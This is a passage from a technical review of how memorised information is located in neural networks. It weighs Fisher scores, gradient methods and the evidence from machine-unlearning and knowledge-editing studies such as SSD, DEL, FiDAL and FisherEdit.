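Maini and colleagues then switched off individual neurons, or channels in convolutional layers, one after another, each time choosing the one that mattered most to a given example, until the network's prediction changed. This took an average of 5.1 neurons or channels for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The important ones were spread over several layers, and much the same layers mattered for both kinds of image. Memorisation can therefore depend on a few neurons or channels without being confined to one layer.

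The location of memorised content depends partly on how developers train the network, as well as on the data. In one experiment, researchers reserved some neurons in each layer for particular training examples and switched all of these neurons off after training. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy in reproducing the wrong training labels fell from 99.3% to 3.1%, while test accuracy rose from 79.3% to 82.7%.

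Studies of language models also disagree. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (Dankers and Titov, 2024) reviews work that places facts in the lower, middle or upper layers, while early results on text memorised word for word mostly point to the lower layers. The studies used different models, methods and definitions of memorisation, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement is real.

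To reduce these differences, Dankers and Titov fine-tuned four language models of similar size on 12 classification tasks, with 15% of the labels wrong. They looked for the responsible layers in four ways. The first was the retraining test. The second swapped layers with those of a model trained on the correct labels. The third trained small classifiers to recognise mislabelled examples from each layer's output. The fourth measured the size of each layer's gradient for forgetting the wrong labels, so it is the closest to a Fisher score.

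Dankers and Titov first tried the methods on models where they knew the answer, because they had allowed the task with wrong labels to change only two of the twelve layers. Retraining and swapping nearly always found one of the right layers. The gradient method's top choice was right just over 60% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. For one of the four models, Pythia, it was barely better than guessing. This is the clearest measurement of how reliably gradient size locates anything, and finding a layer was much easier than picking out single weights. Dankers and Titov advise against relying on gradients alone.

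When all the layers were trained, memorisation was spread across them. Changing one layer usually undid less than 15% of it, and in two tasks examined closely, undoing it completely required changing seven to ten of the twelve layers. Early layers generally mattered more than late ones, apparently because a mislabelled example starts drifting towards its wrong class in the early layers, where the drift is easier to stop. Late layers mattered more in tasks where the model generalised well, such as sorting texts by topic.

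This partly reconciles the two sides. The late-layer view may hold better for tasks a model has learned well than for tasks that are hard for it. But the twelve layers compared were all transformer blocks, so the comparison did not include the final layer, which produces the class scores.

### Gradient size and the direction of learning

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied text that Pythia models had memorised during their original training. They compared memorised passages with others that appeared about as often in the training data, at many points during training. For each passage, they split the effect of a training step into three factors:

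reduction in loss = sensitivity × size of the step × alignment

Sensitivity is the length of the passage's gradient, averaged over the step. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between this gradient and the step, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Sensitivity followed similar trends for memorised and other passages, although it was highest for passages memorised after many repetitions. The alignment between a simulated training step on a passage and the passage's own gradient separated the two groups better. It was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised passages that were repeated often in the training data, around 0.25 for memorised passages that were rare in it, and about 0.18 for text the model had not memorised.

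A Fisher score contains only the first factor. It also squares each slope, which removes the sign needed to tell whether training moved the weight in a helpful direction. Eichin and colleagues' result suggests that a large gradient is weak evidence of memorisation, but they compared whole passages, so sensitivity might still rank the weights within one passage.

For memorised passages, both sensitivity and alignment were highest in the lower layers. But even the fuller measure could mislead. When they ranked single parameters by it, most of the top places went to the input embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers. Setting those parameters to zero damaged the model's handling of ordinary text as well as the memorised passages. They could stop the recitation without much other damage only after excluding the embeddings. A layer can evidently score high because training changes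 it a lot, even if the memory is not stored there.

### Using the size of updates

Another approach uses only how far training moves each weight, not sensitivity. The hypothesis is that changing some of the data would change the final values of the weights those data update most. If this is true, recording the updates could replace training a second model on altered data.

A small informal experiment on handwritten digits tested this. The network had 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and two outputs, and learned to tell 1s and 7s from 6s and 8s. During the second half of this first phase, a running total recorded how much each group of digits had moved each parameter, ignoring the direction. A parameter's share for 1s and 7s was

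a ÷ (a + b)

where a is the total movement due to 1s and 7s and b the total due to 6s and 8s. This has the same form as the contrast score, with movement in place of Fisher information.

Four copies of the network then continued training. The first trained on 6s, 8s and 1s, the second on 6s, 8s and 7s, the third on 1s, 7s and 6s, and the fourth on 1s, 7s and 8s. The difference between the first two copies shows how much a parameter depends on whether the data contain 1s or 7s, and the difference between the other two shows the same for 6s and 8s. If these differences are c and d, then c ÷ (c + d) is a second share to compare with the first.

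The two shares were related, but a straight-line fit accounted for only 28% of the variation for weights (R² = 0.28) and 17% for biases (R² = 0.17). The relationship appeared with a smooth version of ReLU but not with sigmoid units, an older type whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. The write-up does not explain this difference. It also gives the size of the first phase as 1,200 examples in one place and 12,000 in another.

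The comparison with differently trained copies tests the origin claim more directly than any score from a finished model. But the result provides almost no evidence about the last layer, because 78,400 of the network's 78,600 weights are in the first layer. The gradient of a first-layer weight is proportional to the brightness of one pixel, so a pixel that is bright in 1s and 7s and dark in 6s and 8s will raise both shares. This could explain much of the relationship. The experiment also used a single small network and did not measure Fisher information.

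### What a search of the last layer can find

The features entering the last layer can still identify individual training examples. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave each ImageNet photograph one of 100,000 random labels and added an extra layer to a vision transformer, alongside the usual last layer, to predict them. Only this extra layer learned from the random labels, and by the end of training it predicted about 70% of them correctly. The same kind of extra layer failed on the features of an untrained network, so the ability to tell the photographs apart came from training on the ordinary classes.

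A last layer could therefore memorise single examples if it had enough outputs and fitting the data required it. This is usually not needed much, because the earlier layers can already have moved a mislabelled example to its new class. When Becker and colleagues penalised the network for having final features that revealed the random labels, the network still memorised the labels, but in earlier layers: they became harder to predict from the final features and easier to predict from layers 2 to 6.

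If a network was trained as a whole, a Fisher ranking of its last layer most likely shows which features the network uses to give its answers on a dataset. The ranking doesn't cover the lower layers, which contain what the network learned in order to produce those features. If the developer instead kept the features fixed and used the dataset only to train a new last layer, everything the network learned from the dataset is in that layer. Even then, a Fisher score can't show which of the layer's weights the data changed.

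Anyone with the original training data can check which case is closer to their own by applying the retraining test of Maini and colleagues to the last layer. They retrain that layer without the dataset of interest, then measure the network's performance on that dataset. If performance hardly changes, the last layer's weights were not needed to hold what the network learned. A large drop is more informative here than in other layers, because with fixed features and weight decay the retraining can't end at a different solution by accident.

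## Measurements on trained models

Researchers have not planted information in most trained models, so they have no known answer to check a ranking of weights against. They can still measure which layers have the most Fisher information and how much the model relies on the same weights for different data.

### Fisher information by layer

Sun calculated the exact diagonal of the true Fisher for six networks, using 8,192 examples for each. For a task with 100 classes this takes 819,200 backward passes, so it is rarely practical for a whole network. Two were language models. DistilBERT had been fine-tuned to predict whether film reviews were positive, and RoBERTa-base to predict whether one sentence follows from another. The other four combined a pretrained network with a new head whose weights were still random.

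The new head had more Fisher information than any other part of the network both in DistilBERT, set up to sort encyclopedia entries, and in EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier set up for CIFAR-100. In the fine-tuned models, the head had comparatively little, and in RoBERTa-base the middle layers had the most. Because the models and tasks differ, these measurements don't show how much any one head changes during training.

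The pattern probably comes from the way gradients reach the lower layers. The gradient of a head weight depends directly on the error, but the error reaches the layers below only through the head's own weights, which are usually small in a new head. If those weights were all zero, every layer below would score zero and the head would have all of the network's Fisher information, although it had learned nothing. As the head's weights grow during training, more of the error reaches the lower layers. A head with very high scores may therefore have barely started to learn.

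Sun gives a way to estimate the true scores with less compute, for comparing the head with the rest of a network. It multiplies the log-probability of every class on every example by the square root of that probability, treated as a constant, and by a random sign, then takes the gradient of the sum. Squaring this gradient gives the true score on average, because the random signs make the cross terms cancel. With one backward pass per batch, the average error was between 11% and 22% of the true score. The empirical Fisher was off by 17% in the two image classifiers, but by about 54 times the true score in the fine-tuned RoBERTa-base. Parameters with tiny scores can dominate an average of relative errors, so the top of an empirical ranking may be much more accurate than this figure suggests.

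*Where to Adapt Matters* measured the empirical Fisher on maths problems and programming tasks in Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, before any fine-tuning on that data. Averaged over the weights of each transformer block, the Fisher values were generally high in the early blocks, fell in deeper ones and rose again in the last few. The averages cover only the blocks, so the final rise does not include the last layer, the matrix that turns features into token scores.

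The block scores correlated strongly with a quantity that doesn't depend on the right answers. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the features entering and leaving each block, using only the text of each problem. Across four models and both kinds of task, the rank correlation between this similarity and the Fisher score was between −0.76 and −0.91, so blocks that changed their input more tended to have higher scores. Much of the difference between blocks may therefore reflect how the model processes any text, rather than where it stores its knowledge of maths or code.

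The same similarity was useful for choosing which blocks to fine-tune. Training only the blocks that changed their input most gave maths scores 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points higher than training all blocks, and commonsense scores 6.0 to 14.3 points higher. In the smallest model, training the selected blocks also gave better scores than training an equal number of random ones (52.2% against 51.4% in maths, and 31.8% against 27.1% in commonsense reasoning). These results are evidence about where to put new learning, but they don't show where old learning is.

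A search confined to the head always returns a top 1%, even if the head matters little. In a fine-tuned classifier like Sun's, the top 1% of the whole network might include few of those weights. But low Fisher scores don't show that the head learned little, because they also depend on how confident the predictions are and on the scale of the features.

### Comparing datasets by their last-layer Fisher

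Sweeney's method, FisherSketch, predicts which of many datasets would best help adapt a language model to one kind of text. Fine-tuning on each dataset to find the best one takes a lot of compute, so FisherSketch instead compares the datasets' empirical Fisher matrices for the last layer, all computed on the same model.

The comparison is a cosine, called Fisher alignment:

alignment = sum of products of matching entries ÷ (length of the first matrix × length of the second)

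The length of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Alignment is 1 if the two matrices differ only in overall scale, and 0 if every gradient from one dataset is at right angles to every gradient from the other. Alignment includes the interactions between weights that a diagonal score leaves out.

In the last layer, nobody has to build either matrix. Because each gradient is an error vector times a feature vector, the top line of the formula equals the average, over all pairs of one example from each dataset, of

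(a · a′)² × (e · e′)²

where a and e are the features and errors of one example and a′ and e′ those of the other. For datasets A and B in the earlier worked example, the features give 2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.9 and the errors give −0.05, so the top line is 3.61 × 0.0025, or about 0.009. Dividing by the two lengths, 0.595 and 3.435, gives an alignment of 0.0044. The two datasets have almost nothing in common in this layer.

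The same number splits into three factors:

alignment = feature similarity × error similarity × coupling

Feature similarity compares the datasets' average tables of feature products, and error similarity compares their average tables of error products. In the example, these similarities are 0.094 and 0.047. Coupling corrects for which errors occur with which features, and it is 1 here because each dataset has only one example.

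Coupling can matter a lot in larger datasets. For example, two datasets might each contain equal amounts of chemical and legal text, where the two subjects share no features. In one dataset, the model makes mistakes on numbers in the chemical texts and on names in the legal texts. In the other, it makes mistakes on names in the chemical texts and on numbers in the legal texts. Feature similarity and error similarity are both 1, but the coupling and the alignment are both 0. In Sweeney's tests on a vision transformer, the estimate that left out the coupling had a correlation of −0.34 with the exact alignment.

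### Identical features, different weights

Many methods for comparing datasets look only at the features. Sweeney proves that such a method can't determine how similar the last-layer updates will be. Suppose two tasks use the same photographs and the same network, but one sorts the photographs into cats and dogs and the other into indoor and outdoor scenes. Suppose also that the last layer has a row of weights for each of the four classes, and that each task's softmax covers only its own two classes. Each task's errors are then zero in the other task's rows, so e · e′ is zero for every pair of examples, one from each task, and the alignment is zero. The features are identical, so comparing them gives the same result as comparing a task with itself.

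This is an extreme case, built to make the proof simple. Sweeney also varied the share of classes that two tasks had in common, using a small network with fixed features and artificial labels:

| Classes in common | Feature similarity | Error similarity | Fisher alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
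| 0% | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Most of the fall came with the first quarter of the classes. Tasks with no classes in common have a similar effect on a ranking of single weights. In the case from the proof, every weight with a nonzero score would have a contrast score of exactly 0 or 1. This seemingly perfect separation would result from the choice of classes and would appear in an untrained head too.

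A test on Llama-3.1-8B shows the effect with a full vocabulary. Sweeney used three sets of questions, ended every prompt with "The answer is", and changed only the answer words. One version used Yes and No, another True and False, another Correct and Wrong, and another Yes and No swapped. A language model processes text from left to right, so the features at the point where it answers depend only on the prompt and are the same in every version. The test was to predict, for each of six versions, which of the other five would be most useful to fine-tune on.

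Fisher alignment picked the best version 66.7% of the time. Feature similarity was the same for all versions, so it could do no better than guessing, at 20%. When the features don't vary, the errors contain all the useful information, and the errors alone did slightly better than the full alignment, at 72.2%. That is a difference of three choices out of 54, with six versions in each of nine runs.

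The kind of similarity the alignment detected is less clear. The formula squares each product, so it can't distinguish datasets that push a weight in the same direction from datasets that push it in opposite directions. The Yes/No dataset and its swapped version should therefore look much alike, although they teach opposite answers. Fine-tuning on the swapped version might still help in this test, because the loss depends on the probability of the answer word among all 128,256 tokens. Some of the gain could come from learning to reply with one of the two words.

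### Ordinary text and molecules

Feature similarity did as well as Fisher alignment when the datasets were ordinary texts. Sweeney cut 100 datasets from eight public collections, including film reviews, news and encyclopedia articles. For each dataset, the task was to pick the most useful of 24 others. The last column of the table gives the average gain from the chosen dataset as a share of the gain from the best one.

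| Basis for the choice | Best dataset picked | Share of best gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher alignment | 45.7% | 98.4% |
| Features alone | 46.3% | 98.4% |
| Errors alone | 41.3% | 97.7% |
| Errors alone, diagonal only | 44.0% | 97.7% |
| Similar difficulty for the model | 28% | not reported |
| Random choice | 4.2% | 14.8% |

The first four rows are too close to rank with confidence, since the results varied by 2 to 5 percentage points between random seeds. The test also made it easy to get most of the possible gain without choosing the right dataset. Each collection supplied 12 or 13 of the datasets, so the 24 candidates usually included several from the same collection as the target. A method that identified the collection but picked the wrong dataset from it would lose very little, which probably explains how a success rate below 50% gave 98% of the possible gain.

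Feature similarity and Fisher alignment differed more across 700 sets of instructions for different tasks. Their rank correlation was only 0.525, and one pair of tasks had a feature similarity of 0.90 but an alignment of 0.09. Sweeney found that 121 of the tasks had a neighbour with similar features but a clearly different Fisher matrix, while only 11 had a neighbour with a similar Fisher matrix but clearly different features. Matching new prompts to their tasks by Fisher alignment was correct 55.5% of the time, compared with 51.7% using the average features, 54.1% using the features of the last token, and 62.9% using a trained linear classifier.

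Sweeney also tested molecules written as strings of letters and symbols, sorted into nine groups such as brominated or sulphur-containing. Fisher alignment between groups had a rank correlation of 0.53 with how much examples from one group helped the model predict another. The correlation was 0.52 for errors alone and a statistically insignificant 0.37 for features alone. With only 36 pairs of groups, the difference between 0.53 and 0.37 could easily be chance. The model received its 20 examples in the prompt, so none of its weights changed. The result supports Fisher alignment as a measure of how similar two datasets are, but it doesn't test whether training on them would update the same weights.

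### A 16 KB signature

Calculating error similarity directly for Llama-3.1-8B requires a table of average error products for every pair of tokens, which takes about 61 GiB per dataset. FisherSketch replaces this table with a 16 KB signature of 4,096 numbers that also covers the features and the coupling.

To compute one of these numbers, the program draws four random lists of +1s and −1s, two as long as the feature vector and two as long as the error vector. For each example, it takes the dot product of each list with the matching vector and multiplies the four results together. It then averages these products over the dataset. If r is a random list of signs, (r · a)(r · a′) equals a · a′ on average, because the terms that pair different features cancel. With two lists for the features and two for the errors, multiplying the numbers from two datasets gives (a · a′)² × (e · e′)² on average,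 the quantity needed for the alignment. Repeating this with 4,096 sets of lists reduces the noise.

Sweeney could also calculate the true alignment for fine-tuned vision transformers, and the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.79 with it. Computing a signature for 200 texts takes less than five seconds on one A100 graphics processor.

Ranking individual weights still requires the 2.1 GB diagonal, because every number in the signature mixes contributions from all 525 million weights in the last layer. Comparing two signatures can show that datasets are similar, but not which weights make them similar.

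### Components shared by many examples

A dataset's Fisher matrix is an average, so it can hide groups of examples that depend on quite different weights. Matena and Raffel, in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, instead keep a separate true Fisher matrix for each example and look for patterns that recur. Their method, NPEFF, approximates every matrix as a mixture of the same components:

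F for example i ≈ W_i1 h₁h₁ᵀ + W_i2 h₂h₂ᵀ + …

Each h is a direction in which many weights change together, and W_ij is how strongly example i depends on direction j. These strengths can't be negative, and an example can depend on several directions at once. The program first scales all the matrices to the same size, since a few unusual examples with very large Fisher matrices would otherwise dominate. It then starts from random values and alternates between adjusting the directions and the strengths to bring the two sides closer.

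The matrices would be too large to store, so Matena and Raffel compress them with random projections, as FisherSketch does. They then take a step that FisherSketch does not, recovering an approximate direction in the original weights by assuming that only a small share of the weights matter for each component. They leave out the embeddings and normalisation layers to study the model's internal processing, so their results describe its inner layers and not its last layer.

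The main experiments used SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters, on four tasks with between 512 and 2,048 components each. One component in a question-sorting task responded most to questions about losing weight quickly. Another, in a trivia task, responded to questions about the year a famous person died. To check whether such themes were common, Matena and Raffel showed people either a component's top examples or a random group, and asked whether the examples shared a theme. The evaluators saw a definite or possible theme in 78% of the question-sorting components and 90% of the trivia components, compared with 3% and 1% of the random groups.

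Some components corresponded to the correct label even when the model's prediction did not. In film reviews, 15% of components had top examples that all shared the same correct label but received different predictions from the model. A simple classifier that added up the components associated with each label reached 88.7% accuracy, compared with 63.8% for the model itself without examples in its prompt. This improvement required labeled data, because Matena and Raffel used correct labels to decide which components went with which answer. Still, it suggests that Fisher information can reveal distinctions that a model makes internally but that are not reflected in its answers.

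They then moved the model's weights along a component's direction and measured how far its predictions shifted. The table gives the shift on the component's 16 top examples divided by the shift on random examples, averaged over components. The second column is for a version of NPEFF that takes less computation because it uses only the gradient for the model's preferred answer. The third is for a method that sorts examples into clusters with similar gradients and moves the weights along each cluster's average gradient.

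| Task | NPEFF | Preferred answer only | Gradient clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 16.5 | 16.9 | 3.8 |
| Question topics | 22.0 | 25.5 | 14.2 |
| Requests to an assistant | 12.5 | 15.5 | 10.4 |
| Trivia | 45.1 | 51.1 | 33.0 |

The top examples had slightly smaller Fisher matrices than average, so they were not more sensitive in general. The directions therefore affect some kinds of example much more than others. Matena and Raffel tried each direction both forwards and backwards and kept the larger ratio, which somewhat inflates the figures.

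Selective effects also follow from the Fisher matrix, because each example's matrix determines how far a small step shifts the model's predictions on that example, and the method fits its components to those matrices. The test confirms that the recovered directions are accurate enough and that the approximation still holds for the steps used. This is good evidence for the sensitivity claim, but it doesn't show that training on the top examples gave the weights their values.

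The components also depend on how many the researchers ask for. When they ask for more, a component for a general behaviour tends to split into several for more specific ones. Decomposing the same trained model from different random starts gave broadly similar components, with more variation when there were many. Matena and Raffel warn against treating a component as a specific algorithm based on its top examples.

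### From different weights to stored content

A model's predictions on different data are clearly sensitive to different weights, often distinctively enough to identify the data. When Sweeney added code, medical, legal and mathematical texts to an index of 674 other datasets, the signatures matched all 30 new prompts from each subject to the correct subject. Indexing the datasets did not change any weights in the model, Llama-3.1-8B, which had no doubt learned about these subjects from its original training data.

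The measurements would be the same whether a weight's value came from training on the medical texts, on other texts about similar subjects, or on English text in general. More datasets or more accurate Fisher matrices can't distinguish these three sources if they lead to the same weights.

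## Tests that change the located weights

Changing the high-scoring weights is a stronger test than measuring sensitivity because it directly shows whether the model loses what it learned from the dataset while keeping everything else. Researchers disagree about whether it also shows where the model stored that information.

### Designing the test

The researcher ranks the weights, picks a small share of them, and shrinks, resets or retrains those, then measures the model's performance on the dataset of interest and on other data. Making the same change to an equal number of randomly chosen weights in each layer shows whether the ranking mattered. Repeating the test with other ways of locating weights shows whether Fisher information in particular helped.

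The best guide to how much the model should forget is a second model trained from scratch without the dataset. The second model may still do well on the dataset, because a network can usually recognise a photograph of a ship after training on photographs of other ships. Many researchers also run a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to predict whether an example was in its training data.

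The other data should include material close to the dataset. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* compares changes around the concept to be forgotten with those around closely related knowledge and general knowledge. A method that damages everything near its target can look precise if the other data contains only general text.

Tests that measure only outputs can mislead in both directions. Lowering a class's bias in the last layer until the network never predicts that class is enough to make a classifier "forget" it. Accuracy on the class drops to zero and accuracy on the other classes can't fall, but the layers below keep everything they learned about the class.

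The opposite error also happens. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, trained 502 models, leaving out single examples so that they knew what was missing. For 7.8% of the examples in one of their tests, they could detect the deletion only in parts of the internal features that the classifier head does not use. They also tested 20 unlearning methods on an artificial task with pairs of colours and shapes, and only retraining from scratch could delete every pair.

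### Selective synaptic dampening

An early Fisher-based unlearning method, Fisher Forgetting (2020), added noise to a network's weights according to their importance for the data to be forgotten. It changed the whole model and badly damaged its other abilities. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, proposed changing far fewer weights. Their method, SSD, selects a weight if

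score on the data to forget > α × score on all the training data

and then multiplies it by

λ × score on all the training data ÷ score on the data to forget

or leaves it alone if this factor is above 1. With their usual settings for ResNet-18, α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight that scores 20 times as high on the data to forget shrinks to a twentieth of its size. SSD can select weights in any layer, including the last.

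This is close to a cut-off on the contrast score, except that the comparison data include the data to forget. Foster and colleagues did this to compute the comparison scores once and then discard the training data. They expected little difference when the deletion is small. But if the data to forget make up a share f of the training set, the ratio of the two scores can't exceed 1/f. When the data to forget are one of 100 equal classes, a threshold of 10 selects weights that score more than 11 times as high on that class as on the others. With 20 classes, the weights must score more than 19 times as high, and with ten, no weight can exceed the threshold.

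The table shows what happened when Foster and colleagues removed the rocket class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. The last column is the share of rocket images that the membership attack identified as training data.

| Model | Accuracy on rockets | Accuracy on other classes | Identified as training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.9% | 76.3% | 93.4% |
| Retrained without rockets | 0% | 72.8% | 1.0% |
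| Fisher Forgetting | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| SSD | 0% | 74.5% | 2.2% |

SSD changed only 1.7% of the weights and took two minutes, while retraining took half an hour. The low attack score makes this result better evidence than accuracy alone, because changing one bias could have produced the same accuracy.

Their other tests are less clear. When they used SSD to remove 100 random CIFAR-10 images from a ResNet-18, the model's attack score differed from the retrained model's by 1.6 percentage points. The original model's score, before any forgetting, differed by the same amount. When they removed pictures of the sea from a broader class of outdoor scenes, the retrained network still put 91.5% of sea pictures in the right class, but the network treated with SSD put only 75.4% there. SSD had weakened an ability that the network would have learned from the other scenes anyway. A weight can therefore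 have much higher Fisher information on one group of images than on the rest, even when the network could have learned what that weight does without that group.

The main results compare SSD with other unlearning methods, but not with shrinking random weights by the same amount. They show that the procedure can work, but not how much of its success comes from the Fisher ranking.

Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, found that SSD's code takes the shortcut of squaring each batch's average gradient. They corrected this and tested both versions on 75 separately trained networks per task. Accuracy on a forgotten class typically varied between networks by about 0.3 percentage points with the original code, and by about 21 points with the corrected scores and the same settings. Accuracy on the other classes varied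 by roughly 10 points with either version.

Lanyon and colleagues did not retune the settings, so the corrected version might do better with a different threshold. The shortcut probably explains part of the difference. Slopes cancel more in mixed batches than in batches of rockets, which raises the ratio for weights that the rockets consistently push in one direction, so more of them pass the threshold. SSD's published success may therefore depend on the direction of the slopes, which a true or empirical Fisher score ignores.

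### Deletion by Example Localization

Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, developed a method called Deletion by Example Localization, or DEL. It scores each weight by

| weight × total slope on the data to forget |

This score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero, using only the slope. Rescaling a feature doesn't change this score or the product of the squared weight and its Fisher score. Unlike a Fisher score, it adds up the slopes before removing their sign, so examples that push in opposite directions cancel. It also doesn't compare the result with the data to be kept.

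DEL then averages the highest scores within each channel and selects whole channels, from any layer, until it reaches a limit, usually 30% of the network's weights. It resets these weights to random values and retrains them on the data to be kept. In experiments comparing ways of choosing weights, the researchers also retrained the classifier layer each time.

One experiment tests the choice of score separately from the rest of the method. The researchers reset and retrained 15% of a ResNet-18's weights to remove the influence of half the images in two CIFAR-10 classes, about 10% of the training data. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, from a network retrained from scratch, so the ideal is zero in both columns.

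| Score | Unit selected | Data to forget | New test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of slope | Single weights | +7.6 | −3.6 |
| Size of slope | Channels | +12.3 | −1.6 |
| Weight × slope | Single weights | −15.1 | −11.6 |
| Weight × slope | Channels | −1.6 | −4.4 |

The size of the slope gives roughly the same ranking as squaring the gradient of the whole dataset at once, so the first row is the closest to a Fisher ranking of single weights. That method left the network too accurate on the data it should have forgotten. Multiplying the slope by the weight worked well for picking channels but did a lot of damage for picking single weights. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues suggest that judging whole channels smooths out errors in locating individual weights. In the last layer, a channel would be a class's entire row of weights, so the same smoothing would hide which features matter.

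DEL also did better than SSD. On the same forgetting task, with the limit at 30%, DEL's accuracy on the forgotten images was within half a point of the retrained network's, while SSD's was 11.2 points too high. When the data to forget were a random tenth of the training set, SSD came within 1.6 points on those images but lost 11.6 points on the test set, while DEL lost 1.9. A random tenth has nearly the same Fisher scores as the whole set, so there may have been few weights specific to it for SSD to find. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two scores, though, because only DEL retrains the selected weights.

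The researchers also ran the control missing from SSD's main results, replacing each selection of weights with a random one that had the same structure and the same number in each layer, using 16% of the network. Accuracy on the data to forget was 2.9 points too high with DEL's channels and 8.6 with random channels. It was 8.3 points too high with single weights chosen by slope and 13.3 with random weights. They conclude that "beyond doubt" these methods succeed by finding critical parameters.

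The choice of weights clearly helped, but so did their spread over the network. Random channels in DEL's proportions did about as well as single weights chosen by slope. Test accuracy fell slightly more with the located channels than with the random ones, by 2.6 points against 1.9, so the network did not use the located channels only for the data to be forgotten.

Resetting only the layers nearest the output gave poor results unless the reset covered most of the network. Test accuracy stayed high, but the network still recognised too many of the images it should have forgotten. Resetting the layers nearest the input improved forgetting but gave lower test accuracy. This kind of unlearning seems to require changing weights in earlier layers, which a last-layer search can't find.

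### Choosing where to edit a fact

Knowledge editing tries to change a single fact in a language model, such as the host city of the next Olympics. Most methods edit the same layers for every fact. *Fisher-Driven Adaptive Locating for Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces FiDAL, a method that chooses where to edit separately for each fact. FiDAL considers only the weight matrices in the model's feed-forward blocks (MLPs), not the attention layers or the output layer.

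FiDAL gives every weight a multiplier that starts close to 1 and trains the multipliers on the fact for 60 steps. To save memory, it represents the multipliers for each weight matrix with two short lists of numbers. It then computes Fisher scores for these lists, uses them to rank the matrices, and applies an existing editing method to the top one or two. The slope for a multiplier is the weight times the weight's own slope, which is the same product that DEL uses, so FiDAL also takes the size of the weights into account.

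The table shows the results of adding FiDAL to three editing methods on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, using made-up changes to facts from Wikidata. "Aliases" measures whether the model also gives the new fact when the question uses another name for its subject. "Other answers kept" measures whether the model preserves the other correct answers when a question has several.

| Method | New fact learned | Aliases | Reasoning with the fact | Other answers kept |
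|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 98.2 | 78.3 | 39.3 | 42.7 |
| MEMIT with FiDAL | 98.9 | 83.0 | 43.2 | 52.8 |
| UnKE | 99.4 | 76.8 | 35.3 | 48.6 |
| UnKE with FiDAL | 99.4 | 82.1 | 40.1 | 61.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 75.2 | 36.7 | 60.8 |
| AlphaEdit with FiDAL | 99.2 | 81.4 | 38.8 | 63.4 |

The original methods already inserted nearly every fact, so the gains were in using the inserted fact elsewhere and preserving other facts. Editing more matrices preserved other facts less well. With UnKE, the value in the last column fell from 61.1 for one matrix to 56.1 for five. Choosing the matrix added about six minutes per 100 facts.

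FiDAL's choice was evidently better than each method's usual layers. But Xu and colleagues did not compare it with a random matrix or with the best fixed layer for this model, so some of the gain may come from poor default settings. Because FiDAL scores a matrix after training multipliers on the fact, a high score may identify a good place to write a fact without showing where the model stored the old one.

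### Using the scores as protection

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, use Fisher scores to decide which weights an edit should leave alone. FisherEdit always edits one matrix in each of the MLPs in layers 4 to 8. It looks for changes that produce the new facts and preserve earlier edits, while keeping this penalty small:

λ × sum of (score × squared change)

The scores are empirical Fisher scores from 1,000 exam questions unrelated to the edits. If two weights with scores of 4 and 1 could each supply part of a needed change, the penalty is smallest when the first supplies 20% of the change and the second supplies 80%.

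Yang and colleagues made about 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, then replaced parts of the scores to see which parts mattered. For the third row, they set every score outside the top 10% to the layer's median.

| Penalty | New facts learned | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Fisher scores | 99.9 | 90.9 | 75.7 |
| Top 1% of scores set to the median | 99.5 | 90.9 | 74.0 |
| Only the top 10% of scores kept | 99.7 | 91.5 | 74.3 |
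| Same penalty for every weight | 99.9 | 91.0 | 72.2 |

Random scores gave worse results on all three measures. For preserving neighbouring facts, the highest 1% of scores accounted for nearly half the advantage over an equal penalty, so the top of the ranking seems to contain useful information. But the table shows single runs. When the researchers repeated the main experiment with the edits in three random orders, the average for neighbouring facts fell to 73.9, almost the same as AlphaEdit's 73.8. Changing the order affected this result as much as removing the top scores did. FisherEdit's lead on paraphrases was more stable, at 92.7 against 90.2.

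The same work also shows how easily a successful edit can be mistaken for evidence of a theory about location. AlphaEdit is meant to protect existing knowledge by keeping its changes away from directions that this knowledge depends on. Yang and colleagues found that switching this protection off barely altered the results, which depended instead on a general limit on the size of the changes.

An intervention can also make the original ranking outdated. After 1,000 edits with FisherEdit, 61% to 71% of the top 1% of weights in each edited layer were still in the top 1%. *AIM* (2026) compared Fisher scores in the image-processing part of a multimodal model before and after unlearning, and found a cosine similarity of 0.67 to 0.79 on the data to keep and 0.61 to 0.66 on the data to forget. Reusing old scores seems reasonable for protection, and updating them during editing didn't help FisherEdit.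 Reusing them is riskier for SSD, which would use the same stored scores for one deletion after another.

### Does a successful edit reveal a location?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that facts are easiest to change where the model stores them. It located facts with causal tracing, which first adds noise to the words naming a fact's subject so that the model no longer gives the right answer. The method then restores the original internal values at a few neighbouring layers. The more this brings back the right answer, the more information about the fact those layers are assumed to hold.

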